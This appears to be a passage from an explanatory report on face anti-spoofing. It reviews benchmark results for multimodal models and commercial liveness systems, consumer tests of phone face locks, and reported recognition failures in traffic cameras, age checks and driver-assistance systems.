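The filters seem to help overall. When the model could only zoom, its average HTER was 10.6%, and adding one family of filters lowered this to between 8.7% and 9.9%. The quick verdict alone had an HTER of 10.5%. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples gave 20.8%, so the model did not learn to use the tools well on its own.

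It is less clear how far the written reasoning explains the verdicts. TAR-FAS learned from worked examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote after receiving the correct answer, with instructions to match it and never mention it. Gemini also received a small classifier's estimate of how likely each filter's output was to show a spoof. TAR-FAS's final verdicts are more accurate than its quick ones, so the extra steps help, but a remark about "unnatural skin texture" may not be the actual reason for a rejection.

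### The Idiap study: asking, reading and retraining

Fewer developers would need to build a special detector if an ordinary multimodal model could detect spoofed faces. In August 2026, Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland tested this in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models*. They had 16 models with freely available weights rate each face from 0 (definitely a spoof) to 1 (definitely real), without any training for the task.

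The best average ACER over the four old collections was 31.1%, and six of the models averaged between 47.9% and 50.2%, which is close to guessing. One of them, a version of LLaVA-NeXT, scored exactly 50.0% on every collection, as would a program that gave every image the same rating. InternVL3, the model underlying TAR-FAS, had an ACER of 9.2% on CASIA-FASD but 47.3% on Replay-Attack, so it would have seemed nearly usable if tested only on CASIA-FASD.

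CASIA-FASD was also the easiest collection for several of the other models, which fits the example of the man with the picture. Its images may have been among the web images these models were trained on, as Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues warn, but this is unlikely to be the main reason it was easy, because Replay-Attack is just as public and was hard for nearly all of them.

A model's written rating may leave out information that it has. The researchers therefore read the scores that four of the models gave to 40 ways of writing "yes" or "no" and trained a small network to judge the face from those scores. They also discarded the language model and used only the image encoder. With 30 different encoders, they first kept the encoder frozen and trained a single layer on its embeddings. They then fine-tuned the encoders with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights $W$ in place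 and adds a correction:

$$\tilde W = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} AB$$

Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. $A$ has $r = 8$ columns and $B$ has 8 rows, so together they contain far fewer numbers than $W$. If $W$ is 1,000 × 1,000, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

The table shows average ACERs for tests on the collection used for training ("same collection") and for the 12 ways of training on one of the four collections and testing on another ("other collections").

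| Method | Model | Same collection | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a rating | InternVL3-8B | 31.3% | 33.4% |
| Reading "yes" and "no" scores | InternVL3-8B | 16.2% | 36.0% |
| Frozen encoder | InternViT-6B | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| Frozen encoder | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Fine-tuned encoder | InternViT-6B | 0.7% | 39.8% |
| Fine-tuned encoder | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.4% | 19.8% |
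| Specialist detector | DeepPixBiS | 3.4% | 43.1% |
| Specialist detector | FLIP-MCL | 0.7% | 22.9% |

Tests with frozen encoders confirm that embeddings from general training still contain traces of prints and screens. A single layer on top of InternViT-6B achieved an ACER of 1.6%. On other collections, however, this detector was hardly better than prompting InternVL3, so the layer must have learned mostly features specific to the collection it was trained on.

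Fine-tuning brought the error of nearly every encoder close to zero on data like its training data, so those results no longer distinguish good detectors from bad ones. On other data, it lowered the error of CLIP ViT-B/16 by about 12 points but raised that of InternViT-6B by about 8. InternViT-6B fell from first place when frozen to 26th of 30 after fine-tuning, by overall average, so choosing the best frozen encoder and then fine-tuning it would have been a poor strategy.

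The lowest average error on other collections, 19.8%, also combines very different results. A fine-tuned encoder from LLaVA-NeXT had this average too. Its ACER over all four collections was only 3.5% when it was trained on Replay-Attack, one of the four, but 21.4% when it was trained on OULU-NPU, which has more varied cameras. Some other encoders had lower error when trained on OULU-NPU. The 3.5% is the best of 120 results, so it may be partly luck.

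Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also fine-tuned InternVL3 on questions about OULU-NPU images. They adapted its language model and left its image encoder unchanged. Its ACER was 3.2% on that collection and 8.3%, 16.2% and 26.6% on the three others. These error rates are much lower than the untrained model's, but the full model takes about half a second per image on a powerful processor, roughly 264 times as long as an encoder alone.

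### Closed models

The Idiap study covers only open models with 2 to 13 billion weights, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Wang and colleagues tested closed models, without special training, on images from WMCA, SiW-Mv2 and a third collection, and one did far better. Gemini 3 Pro had an HTER of 6.8%, compared with 28.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.7% for GPT-5.2.

Wang and colleagues' detector, FAS-R1, had an HTER of 1.2% in the same test, but they had trained it on images from the same collections. When they tested it on a collection they had not trained it on, its HTER was between 5.3% and 6.4%. The test images differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Gemini 3 Pro may be about as good as a specialised detector in unfamiliar conditions. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues concluded that prompting an ordinary model is not a usable method. Their conclusion therefore holds for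 the models they tested but may not hold for stronger ones. Neither group tested the models released in autumn 2026.

Yu and colleagues tested three other closed models on CelebA-Spoof. GPT-4o accepted 7.0% of the spoofs and rejected 25.2% of the real people, while Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 30.5% and rejected 1.3%. Their ACERs are almost the same, 16.1% and 15.9%, although the two models mostly make opposite errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, an earlier Google model, accepted 54.0% of the spoofs and rejected none of the real people.

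### Where the threshold comes from

A published error rate depends on who chose the threshold and which images they used to choose it. The careful procedure is to choose it on a development (validation) set. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues find the threshold at which the two error rates are equal on the development set, then apply it to the test images. MSU-MFSD originally had no development set, so *Deep Transfer Across Domains for Face Anti-spoofing* (2019) made one from half of the test set. *Federated Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) instead took the threshold from the collections used for training.

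Choosing the threshold on the test images gives a lower error rate, which measures how well the scores could separate real faces from spoofs if somebody already knew the right answers. In the earlier example of the noisy camera, this choice would lower the ACER from 50% to 0%. Zhang and colleagues define HTER for TAR-FAS without giving a rule for the threshold, so it is unclear whether a customer could achieve its 7.5% error rate.

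The Idiap results give a cleaner estimate of how much the threshold matters. FaceLLM, a version of InternVL3 adapted to describe faces, received no training in spoof detection, so its score for an image is the same whichever collection is treated as home. Its average ACER was 32.2% with a threshold from the development set of the collection being tested, and 42.4% with a threshold from one of the other collections. Changing the threshold alone therefore raised the error by about 10 percentage points, compared with only 2 for InternVL3.

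Huang and Nie (2024), in *A visualization method for data domain changes in CNN networks*, describe the choice of threshold as an open problem even when conditions stay the same. They propose setting it from the distribution of scores on the training images. They also found that shrinking and blurring the training images improved detection on new collections. Blur destroys moiré and paper grain, which can reveal a fake, but it also destroys the fine noise of a particular camera, so the detector has to rely on larger and perhaps more stable signs.

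### Old collections and new spoofs

The four old collections are probably too similar to one another to show how a detector would do somewhere new. TAR-FAS had an HTER of 1.9% on OULU-NPU and 0.4% on Replay-Attack when trained on the three other old collections, but 14.5% and 5.8% when trained on CelebA-Spoof, which has many more people and types of spoof. The larger and more varied training set presumably gave worse results because the old collections share features that it lacks, such as similar laboratory recordings of people facing the camera. *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020) had already warned that tests between collections can also be optimistic.

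FLIP's results depend just as much on the test. Its HTER is 3.0% after training on three old collections and testing on the fourth, and 18.7% after training on CelebA-Spoof and testing on 11 others. FLIP's best version had an ACER of 22.9% in the Idiap study, which trained on one old collection at a time. The test on the four old collections also no longer separates the leading detectors. I-FAS and TAR-FAS both score 1.3% on it, although they differ by nearly 4 points on the 11 collections. Before either detector appeared, *Advancing Cross-Domain Generalizability in Face Anti-Spoofing* (2024) checked the old test against CelebA-Spoof and SiW-Mv2 and proposed a different measure of robustness.

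Researchers keep adding datasets for other conditions. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), from November, covers distances from 1 to 100 metres and two types of sensor.

The four older collections consist mostly of prints and replayed videos, so a detector trained on three of them and tested on the fourth has usually been trained on the same kinds of spoof it is tested on. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues list this among the limits of their study, along with the use of single frames, which rules out pulse, blinking and other movement as evidence. *CASIA-SURF* (2019) took a step towards harder tests by training on three kinds of paper spoof and testing on three others.

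*Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) changes the collection and the kind of spoof at the same time. Its detector trains only on real faces and learns descriptions of spoofs it has never seen. It beat recent methods in 23 of 27 such tests. This is encouraging, although tests can only include spoofs that somebody has already thought of.

A detector might also give no verdict on an unfamiliar image. *Confidence Aware Learning for Reliable Face Anti-spoofing* (2024) found that existing methods performed poorly on unknown spoofs, and that its own detector did considerably better when it skipped the 30% of images on which it was least confident. A phone could ask for a passcode in such cases. But if real users made up a large part of that 30%, many would soon stop using the face lock.

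## Independent tests of phones and identity checks

Banks and phone buyers get a finished product with a decision threshold that someone else chose. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* that vendors can train on academic collections, which makes scores on those collections a poor guide to how well a product works. Several organizations that don't sell detectors therefore test products with their own images, volunteers and spoofs.

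### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

In early 2023, NIST received 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers and ran them on about 21,000 images of real faces and 20,000 of spoofs. NIST kept the images on its own computers, so nobody could train on them. The software is now almost four years old and its error rates are out of date, but the differences between spoofs are still instructive.

Ngan and colleagues used nine kinds of spoof. They named only those that several developers' algorithms detected well, and identified the others only by number to discourage developers from tuning their software to particular spoofs. The table covers impersonation, in which somebody tries to pass as another person. It gives the share of spoofs wrongly accepted as genuine (APCER) at the threshold where 1% of genuine presentations are wrongly classified as spoofs (BPCER).

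| Spoof | Best algorithm | Tenth best | Four algorithms combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Print or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 7% | 47% | 0.4% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 59% | 10% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 42% | 0.6% |

More than half of the 82 algorithms accepted about 90% or more of the Type 1 spoofs. The perfect score on silicone masks is based on 207 images, so the true error rate could still be as high as 1.4%.

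The edge of the picture and the hands holding it are usually visible in the ordinary print and screen images but not in the zoomed ones, on which every algorithm made more errors. Of the four algorithms that had caught all the ordinary prints and screens, three accepted 0.5%, 1.1% and 2.8% of the zoomed ones. The fourth dropped out of the top ten, so it accepted at least 6%. Some of the success on ordinary prints therefore came from spotting the hands or the frame, as with TAR-FAS and the man holding his own picture.

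Rankings also depend on the threshold. When algorithms could accept at most 1% of Type 1 spoofs, one from iProov did best, rejecting 6.9% of real faces, but it tied for last when the limit was instead 1% of real faces rejected. It returned no result for 1.6% of the real images, and NIST counts a missing result as a rejection, so no threshold could bring its rejection rate for real faces down to 1%.

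For the last column of the table, Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four good algorithms. Each score runs from −1 (certainly real) to 1 (certainly a spoof). If one algorithm gives a spoof −0.3 and the others give it 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the sum is 1.6, which still indicates a spoof despite the one negative score. On Type 1, the four accepted 7%, 10%, 13% and 18% of the spoofs individually but only 0.4% together, presumably because they mostly missed different images.

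The researchers picked the four products because they did well in this same test, so the combined result looks somewhat better than it should. A weak product can also make a combination perform worse than some of its members. In a separate task, where the person only wants to avoid recognition, another combination of four accepted 15% of the zoomed prints and screens, although two of its members accepted only 7% and 12% on their own. Combining products also takes more time. The four in the table needed about 11 seconds per image in total, or just under 4 if they ran in parallel.

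### The Homeland Security test of 2024

NIST's test had no live users, but the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since run two rounds of tests with paid volunteers and ordinary phones at a facility in Maryland. The tests cover online identity checks, in which a person takes a selfie and photographs an identity document. Active systems run the whole process with a volunteer, while passive systems receive images that the testers have already taken.

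The first round, in 2024, covered six active and 15 passive systems, with about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 spoof attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Two active and two passive systems stopped every spoof. The worst system accepted 88% of prints and screens, though the median rate was 2%.

DHS wanted both error rates below 3%. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that no active system achieved this for real users. The best rejected 3.5% of them and the worst 58.6%. Nine of the 15 passive systems met the limit, but they were given well-lit images that volunteers had taken under the testers' supervision. Active systems failed for 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of older people.

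### Real users in the dark

In a study sponsored by DHS, Howard and colleagues measured how much the good light and supervision had helped. In September 2024 they photographed 634 volunteers with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. About half of the volunteers posed in office light and in near darkness while a staff member guided them. All of them also used an app that gave on-screen instructions and took the picture automatically. The researchers then ran the images through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject 1% of real users.

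The table shows each system's BPCER on whichever phone gave the worst result.

| System | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Seven of the nine systems stayed below 3% in office light, four did with automatic capture, and only system G did in low light. The phone made a large difference. In low light, system C rejected 66% of the iPhone images, 38% of the Pixel images and 4% of the Samsung images.

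Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between systems and between phones. In it, low light multiplies the odds of a rejection by about 4.06. A typical system has a BPCER of 1.4% in office light, meaning it rejects 1.4% of real users, which is odds of about 0.014. Low light raises those odds to 0.057, or a BPCER of 5.4%. Automatic capture roughly doubles the office-light odds, for a BPCER of 2.8%, but the app may not be the only cause, because the light in those sessions was also warmer and came more from the front.

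The study included no spoofs, so it doesn't show how many system G would accept. Rejections of real users can still weaken security indirectly. If customers complain that the check fails in the evening, the operator may loosen the threshold, and the system will then accept more spoofs in daylight as well.

### The rally of 2025

DHS held the second round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, in 2025, and the results for spoof detection came out in March 2026. For each measure, DHS set a threshold that a system must meet to be fit for use, and a stricter goal. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, describes three classes of spoof. Class A takes little effort and consists of prints and screens. Class B takes moderate effort and includes masks and cut-out photographs. Class C requires special equipment or more money.

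According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the 12 passive systems met the BPCER threshold, and three of those also met the goal. Only one passive system met the APCER threshold. Of the six active systems, two met the BPCER threshold and three met the APCER threshold. One passive and one active system met every threshold.

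| System | Spoofs accepted (APCER) | Real users rejected (BPCER) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | below 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| IDEMIA Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io, active | 0% | 3.4% on Android, about 6% on iPhone | under 20 seconds |

Identy.io missed full marks only because its BPCER on the iPhone was about 1 percentage point above the 5% threshold. The APCER threshold must lie between 3.3%, which passed, and roughly 14%, the second-best passive system's rate, which failed.

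Paravision concludes that its passive system beat the best active one on security, convenience and speed. The comparison of speed is unfair, because the passive system's 2.3 seconds is the time the software needs to process an existing image, while the active system's 23 seconds covers a person's whole session with the phone. The BPCERs are not quite comparable either, because users who can't follow an active system's instructions add to its BPCER, and a passive system gives no instructions.

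It is hard to tell whether products improved between the two rounds. Two active systems met the BPCER limit in the rally and none did in 2024, but DHS had raised the limit from 3% to 5%. IDEMIA's 4.8% would have exceeded the earlier limit. The results on spoofs look worse, since four systems stopped every spoof in 2024 and only Identy.io's did in the rally. Biometric Update identifies one of those four as IDEMIA's. If that is right, the company went from accepting no spoofs to accepting 3.3%, which suggests that the spoofs became harder to detect, though the product may also have changed.

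### One hundred thousand identity checks

Suppose a bank runs 100,000 identity checks and 1% of them are spoofs. With an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER of 0.5%, the numbers of accepted spoofs and rejected customers are

$$1{,}000 \times 0.017 = 17 \qquad\qquad 99{,}000 \times 0.005 = 495$$

The system also stops 983 spoofs, so about a third of its rejections are mistakes. If only 0.1% of the checks are spoofs, it accepts about two of them and still rejects about 500 honest customers. Five out of six rejections are then mistakes, although neither error rate has changed. Staff who review the rejections will mostly see honest people and may start approving everyone.

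A system with Identy.io's rates on the iPhone would accept none of the 1,000 spoofs and reject 5,940 customers. Compared with the first system, it would reject 5,445 more customers and stop 17 more spoofs, or about 320 more rejections for each additional spoof stopped. With the Android rate, that figure falls to about 170. The stricter system is worthwhile if a rejection costs the bank 2 dollars of staff time and a stolen account costs it thousands, but not if many of the rejected customers go to another bank.

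Most systems let a rejected user try again, which helps honest customers but also gives an impostor more chances. If every attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 16% of the time. But a print that fails once will usually fail again for the same reason, so the chance is probably lower for an impostor who keeps using the same spoof. One who switches to a different spoof after each failure may do better.

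### Anonymous results and selective announcements

Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* notes that DHS replaces the vendors' names with aliases in its published results. The Maryland facility posts the full results publicly, but a buyer can link a result to a product only if the vendor reveals its alias. Only vendors with good results have an obvious reason to do this, so people outside the test can't easily find out who sells the active system that came last on every measure.

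Aliases also change between rounds. Paravision was P9 in the rally, but Paravision (2025) gives its alias in the 2024 round as P8. The P9 that stopped every spoof in 2024 was another company's system.

The tests use several measures and cover two groups of systems, so many vendors can claim to have come first in something. After the 2024 round, three companies made such claims, all of which may be true. IDEMIA claimed the highest accuracy and fairness, and Paravision claimed the lowest combined error rate. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that ID R&D presented itself as the one company whose passive system had caught every spoof and met the usability threshold on multiple phones.

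The announcements of March 2026 are easier to check against one another. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) called itself the only provider to meet all the thresholds for active systems, which is correct but leaves out Paravision's better error rates in the passive group. IDEMIA revised its wording about spoof detection a week after publication. Incode described itself as a top performer because its passive system had the second-lowest APCER. Paravision reported that the second-lowest rate was eight times its own rate of 1.7%, which would mean that Incode's system accepted about one spoof in seven.

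Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that the company Aware entered one active and one passive system. Aware says its active system stopped all class A and B spoofs, and its passive system stopped all class C spoofs. But the press release *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) states that only Identy.io's system stopped every spoof. Aware's active system must therefore have accepted at least one class C spoof, and its passive system at least one spoof from class A or B, the cheaper kinds.

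*DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reported in October that DHS had set benchmarks for a second rally, with harder datasets and a new deepfake detection test, and that it plans to publish named results from the third.

### Spoofs that developers can prepare for

Every spoof in NIST's test appears in public documents, including those that Ngan and colleagues did not name, so developers could have built defences against all of them. Developers can prepare for much of the DHS test too. Identy.io says it had already passed a commercial laboratory's tests with spoofs equivalent to classes A and B. In the 2024 round, 10 of the 12 combinations of active system and phone type met the limit for class A, but only six met it for classes B and C.

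An APCER averaged over several kinds of spoof can also be low when one kind often works, and an impostor can choose that kind. A perfect score covers only the kinds tested. Testers make a fixed number of attempts with spoofs they have planned, while somebody with a copy of the product can experiment in private for months.

NIST's test does not cover images that an impostor feeds directly into the software instead of holding something up to the camera. Detecting these images depends on securing the phone and its camera connection, which is a different problem from recognising a look-alike.

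### Phones that open for a photograph

Consumer groups run a much simpler test on phones, holding a printed photograph of the owner in front of the phone to see whether it unlocks. Speight, in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, reports that the British group Which? has unlocked 133 of the 208 models it has tested since October 2022, or 64%. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025.

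These are percentages of models, so they are not APCERs. A phone that unlocks for nearly every photograph and one that unlocks only occasionally may both count as failures. The changes from year to year may also mean little, because Which? tests roughly 60 phones a year, and a few more cheap models in one year could account for most of a 9-point difference.

The Dutch Consumentenbond got similar results. According to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026), a photograph unlocked 92 (69%) of the 133 phones that the group had tested since June 2023 and that were still on sale in July 2026. By coincidence, 133 is also the number of phones that failed Which?'s tests. The failures included an expensive phone, the €1,250 Samsung S25 Ultra. The two groups tested some of the same models, so their results are not entirely independent.

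Apple's phones and the "Pro" models of some other brands, such as Honor, are much harder to fool because they measure depth. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face. Because the projector and the camera sit a short distance apart, the position of each dot in the camera's image depends on how far away that part of the face is. A printed photo is flat, however good the image is, so it lacks the depth of a real face.

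Phones can pass without depth sensing. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 rely on software and an ordinary camera, and the Consumentenbond found face unlocking safe on all the Google phones it tested. The Samsung Galaxy S26 series also passed in tests by Which?, although the S25 series had failed. At least in these tests, good software could evidently detect printed photos from traces in the phone's own images.

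Phones that fail still have some protection. Android sorts face locks into classes, and Google's recent Pixels meet the strictest, Class 3, which is secure enough to approve payments. Fairphone told Which? that its face lock is only Class 1, so Android blocks it from approving anything in financial apps. Most British banking apps ask for a fingerprint or PIN instead. Somebody with the phone and a photograph of its owner could still read the owner's messages and send email, which may be enough to reset other passwords.

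Motorola and Honor replied that their simpler face locks are meant for convenience. That is a choice about which errors to tolerate. A phone that fails to recognize its owner in a dark bedroom annoys them every night, while most owners will never learn that a photograph would have unlocked it. The consumer tests don't measure how often a phone rejects its owner, so a phone that never unlocked for anyone would pass.

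Which? accepts such a trade-off only if the phone clearly warns its owner during set-up. It found 27 Motorola and OnePlus models that could be unlocked with a photograph and didn't give an adequate warning. OnePlus disagrees, and points to a notice that users must read before turning the feature on. The Consumentenbond wants phones to have a good face lock or none.

Face locks have not become safer on average since these tests began. Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo* describes an early Consumentenbond test in which photographs unlocked 42 of 110 phones, or 38%. The share in Consumentenbond's tests had reached 43% by 2023 and is now 69%. It may have risen because face unlocking has spread to cheaper phones with simpler software, but the brands that pass have also changed. For example, OnePlus phones resisted the photographs in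 the early test, but the OnePlus 15 failed the latest one.

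## Reported failures in cars, street cameras, age checks and robots

The public usually learns of failures in ordinary use from a police statement, a news report or a regulator's file. Some are accidents, such as crashes in fog, and others happen when someone tries to fool the system, either to get past it or to study it.

### A face on the side of a bus

In November 2018, a traffic camera in the Chinese city of Ningbo picked up the face of Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the appliance maker Gree Electric. The camera was part of a system that identifies people who cross on a red light and shows them on a screen in the street. Shen's *Facial recognition camera catches top businesswoman "jaywalking"* says the screen is meant for "naming and shaming". The South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking* reports that the face came from an advertisement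 on a moving bus. The system treated it as a pedestrian and, according to Engadget's *Chinese facial recognition confuses bus ad with jaywalker* (2018), displayed Dong's name and government ID but got her surname wrong.

The traffic police admitted the mistake on the social network Weibo the same day. The system had matched the right face but treated an advertising portrait on a bus as a pedestrian. Such a portrait may be easier to match than a real pedestrian, since it is usually sharp, well lit and turned towards the viewer. Buses normally drive over a crossing while pedestrians have a red light, so a face on a bus will nearly always cross on red. A rule that accepts only moving faces would not have helped, because the portrait was moving with the bus.

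*AI Mistakes Bus Side Ad for Famous CEO, Charges Her With Jaywalking* (Tang, 2018) reports that the police said they had upgraded the system to prevent such errors. Engadget found it unclear what they could have changed. The system could ignore any face within the outline of a vehicle, but it would then miss a jaywalker in front of a bus. It could instead look for a body below the face, but this would fail if the advertisement showed the whole person.

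The police deleted the offence, and the harm to Dong was probably small. But passers-by could recognise Dong, and most people in advertisements are less famous. A wrong match with one of them might never have reached the news, so this case doesn't show how often Ningbo's cameras picked up faces from advertisements on buses.

### Game characters that pass for adults

Since 25 July 2025, British rules have required many websites to check their users' ages, and some sites do this by estimating age from a face. The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2*, citing The Verge, reports that Dany Sterkhov quickly found a way past the checks on Reddit and Discord. The user opens photo mode in the video game *Death Stranding 2* and points a phone at the on-screen face of its hero, Sam Bridges, which the check accepts as an adult's. Journalists at PC Gamer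 confirmed that the trick worked, according to GamesRadar+'s *UK's controversial online safety law requires Discord users to scan their face*.

As in Ningbo, the software was partly right. The character has the face of the actor Norman Reedus, who is well over 18, so the age estimate was reasonable for the face on the screen. But the software wrongly treated that face as belonging to the person holding the phone. An age check is also easier to fool than a phone's face lock, because a picture of any adult will do, not just one of a particular person.

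To guard against pictures, Discord asked for a video selfie and gave instructions such as "close your mouth", which nobody could carry out with a printed photograph like those used in the consumer tests of phones. But the instructions tested whether the user could control the expression of the face on camera, and the game's photo mode lets a player change Sam's about as easily as their own. Asking users to pass a hand in front of the face would defeat this particular trick, though a player could hold a hand in front of the screen, and some honest users would fail the check too.

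Discord's published privacy assurance was that the selfie video never leaves the user's device. If so, the company presumably has no recordings it could check to count how many showed game characters. The Verge's *Reddit and Discord's UK age verification can be defeated* says that players used the trick all weekend, but its opening account gives no number. It also notes that a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country, gets around the checks easily. Better spoof detection would therefore keep out only some of the minors who want to get in.

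### Pedestrians made of light

Driver-assistance systems can also mistake pictures for real objects. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial systems. When they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, a Tesla Model X braked for it. When they inserted a road sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road.

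This was again a change of physical presentation, because the pedestrian was a patch of light with no depth. Teslas of that period also had radar, which receives no echo from a projected figure. A second sensor helps only if the software can use its data to override the camera's detection. There is good reason for caution about allowing this, because ignoring a real pedestrian whom the radar missed can be fatal, while braking for a projected one may cause a collision from behind. Accepting a look-alike is therefore often the less harmful error in a car, unlike at a pet door.

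The attack worked on those systems under the conditions the researchers arranged. The experiments don't show that anyone has used it on the road, and the cars' software has changed a great deal since.

### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

The opposite error is to miss a real pedestrian. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, tested for this at night with an adult-sized dummy. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes how three cars from 2023 approached a crosswalk at 25 miles (40 km) per hour while the dummy crossed from one side or the other. Nobody braked manually, so the car had to avoid the dummy on its own.

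The researchers tested with no street lighting, 10 lux and 20 lux (the level that US guidelines recommend). They dressed the dummy in black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. These strips reflect headlights back towards the car, and their movement helps drivers recognise a walking person.

The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of its 59 and the Subaru Forester in one of its 53. The table shows how much the Honda and the Mazda slowed on average with low beams, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A figure of 100% would mean the car always stopped in time, while 30% would mean it hit the dummy at about 17.5 miles per hour.

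| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The cars did worst when the dummy wore strips. This was clearest with the Mazda, which slowed for the dummy in plain black clothes at every level of lighting but never when strips were added. The Subaru's only collision was also with the dummy in strips, though the car had slowed by 82%.

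Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The Honda and the Mazda averaged only four or five runs per combination of clothing and lighting, so a single run without braking can lower a figure by 20 points or more. The Honda probably isn't worse at detecting white clothes at 20 lux than at 10. High beams did seem to help. With black clothes and no street lighting, the Honda slowed by 40% with high beams and 0% without them, and the Mazda by 68% and 30%.

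These tests varied both the lighting and the pedestrian's appearance, and nobody knows exactly why the strips caused trouble. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate bright pieces instead of a person. Subaru's system uses two cameras side by side, which can measure the distance to an obstacle before the software has recognised it, and this may be why clothing hardly affected the Forester's results. But the other two cars had radar, which also measures distance, so measuring distance is evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

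The Honda had earned IIHS's "advanced" rating in an earlier night test, in which the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design for the dummy. The dummy is itself a look-alike, so a car that could tell it from a person and ignored it would fail the test.

These collision rates depend on the cars, clothes and lighting that the researchers chose, so they do not predict how many pedestrians such cars hit. Crash records are better for that. IIHS cites earlier research that found automatic braking reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads.

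### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating crashes that involved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone.

NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes as of March 2026, with one death and one injury. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that the cameras' view had deteriorated or warned the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead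 or never detected it.

FSD therefore seems to have failed both to recognise what was on the road and to detect that it could no longer do so. The second failure is especially dangerous because a driver who gets no warning has little reason to take over. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA asks whether public statements such as Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" are accurate. It also asks why Tesla changed one warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

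The inquiry generally excludes darkness alone, because the letter defines reduced visibility as something the car cannot clear, and headlights can usually deal with darkness.

Tesla began work on an update to its detection of poor visibility in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company has also said that "direct photon counting" removes the problem of glare. This presumably means using the sensor's raw counts, which preserve differences in brightness that ordinary image processing discards. It could help in moderate glare, but pixels saturated by the sun all have the same raw count. Fog also prevents much of the light from the car ahead from reaching the camera, and raw counts cannot recover that light.

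A more sensitive warning system would also interrupt drivers in harmless haze. NHTSA asked Tesla for the numbers of missed and false detections and for any changes meant to reduce needless braking. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about needless braking.

The inquiry has been an engineering analysis since March 2026 and covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. Chakraborty (2026) explains in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that the agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have sought a recall or closed the inquiry, and the defect is still an allegation.

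### Why nine crashes do not give a crash rate

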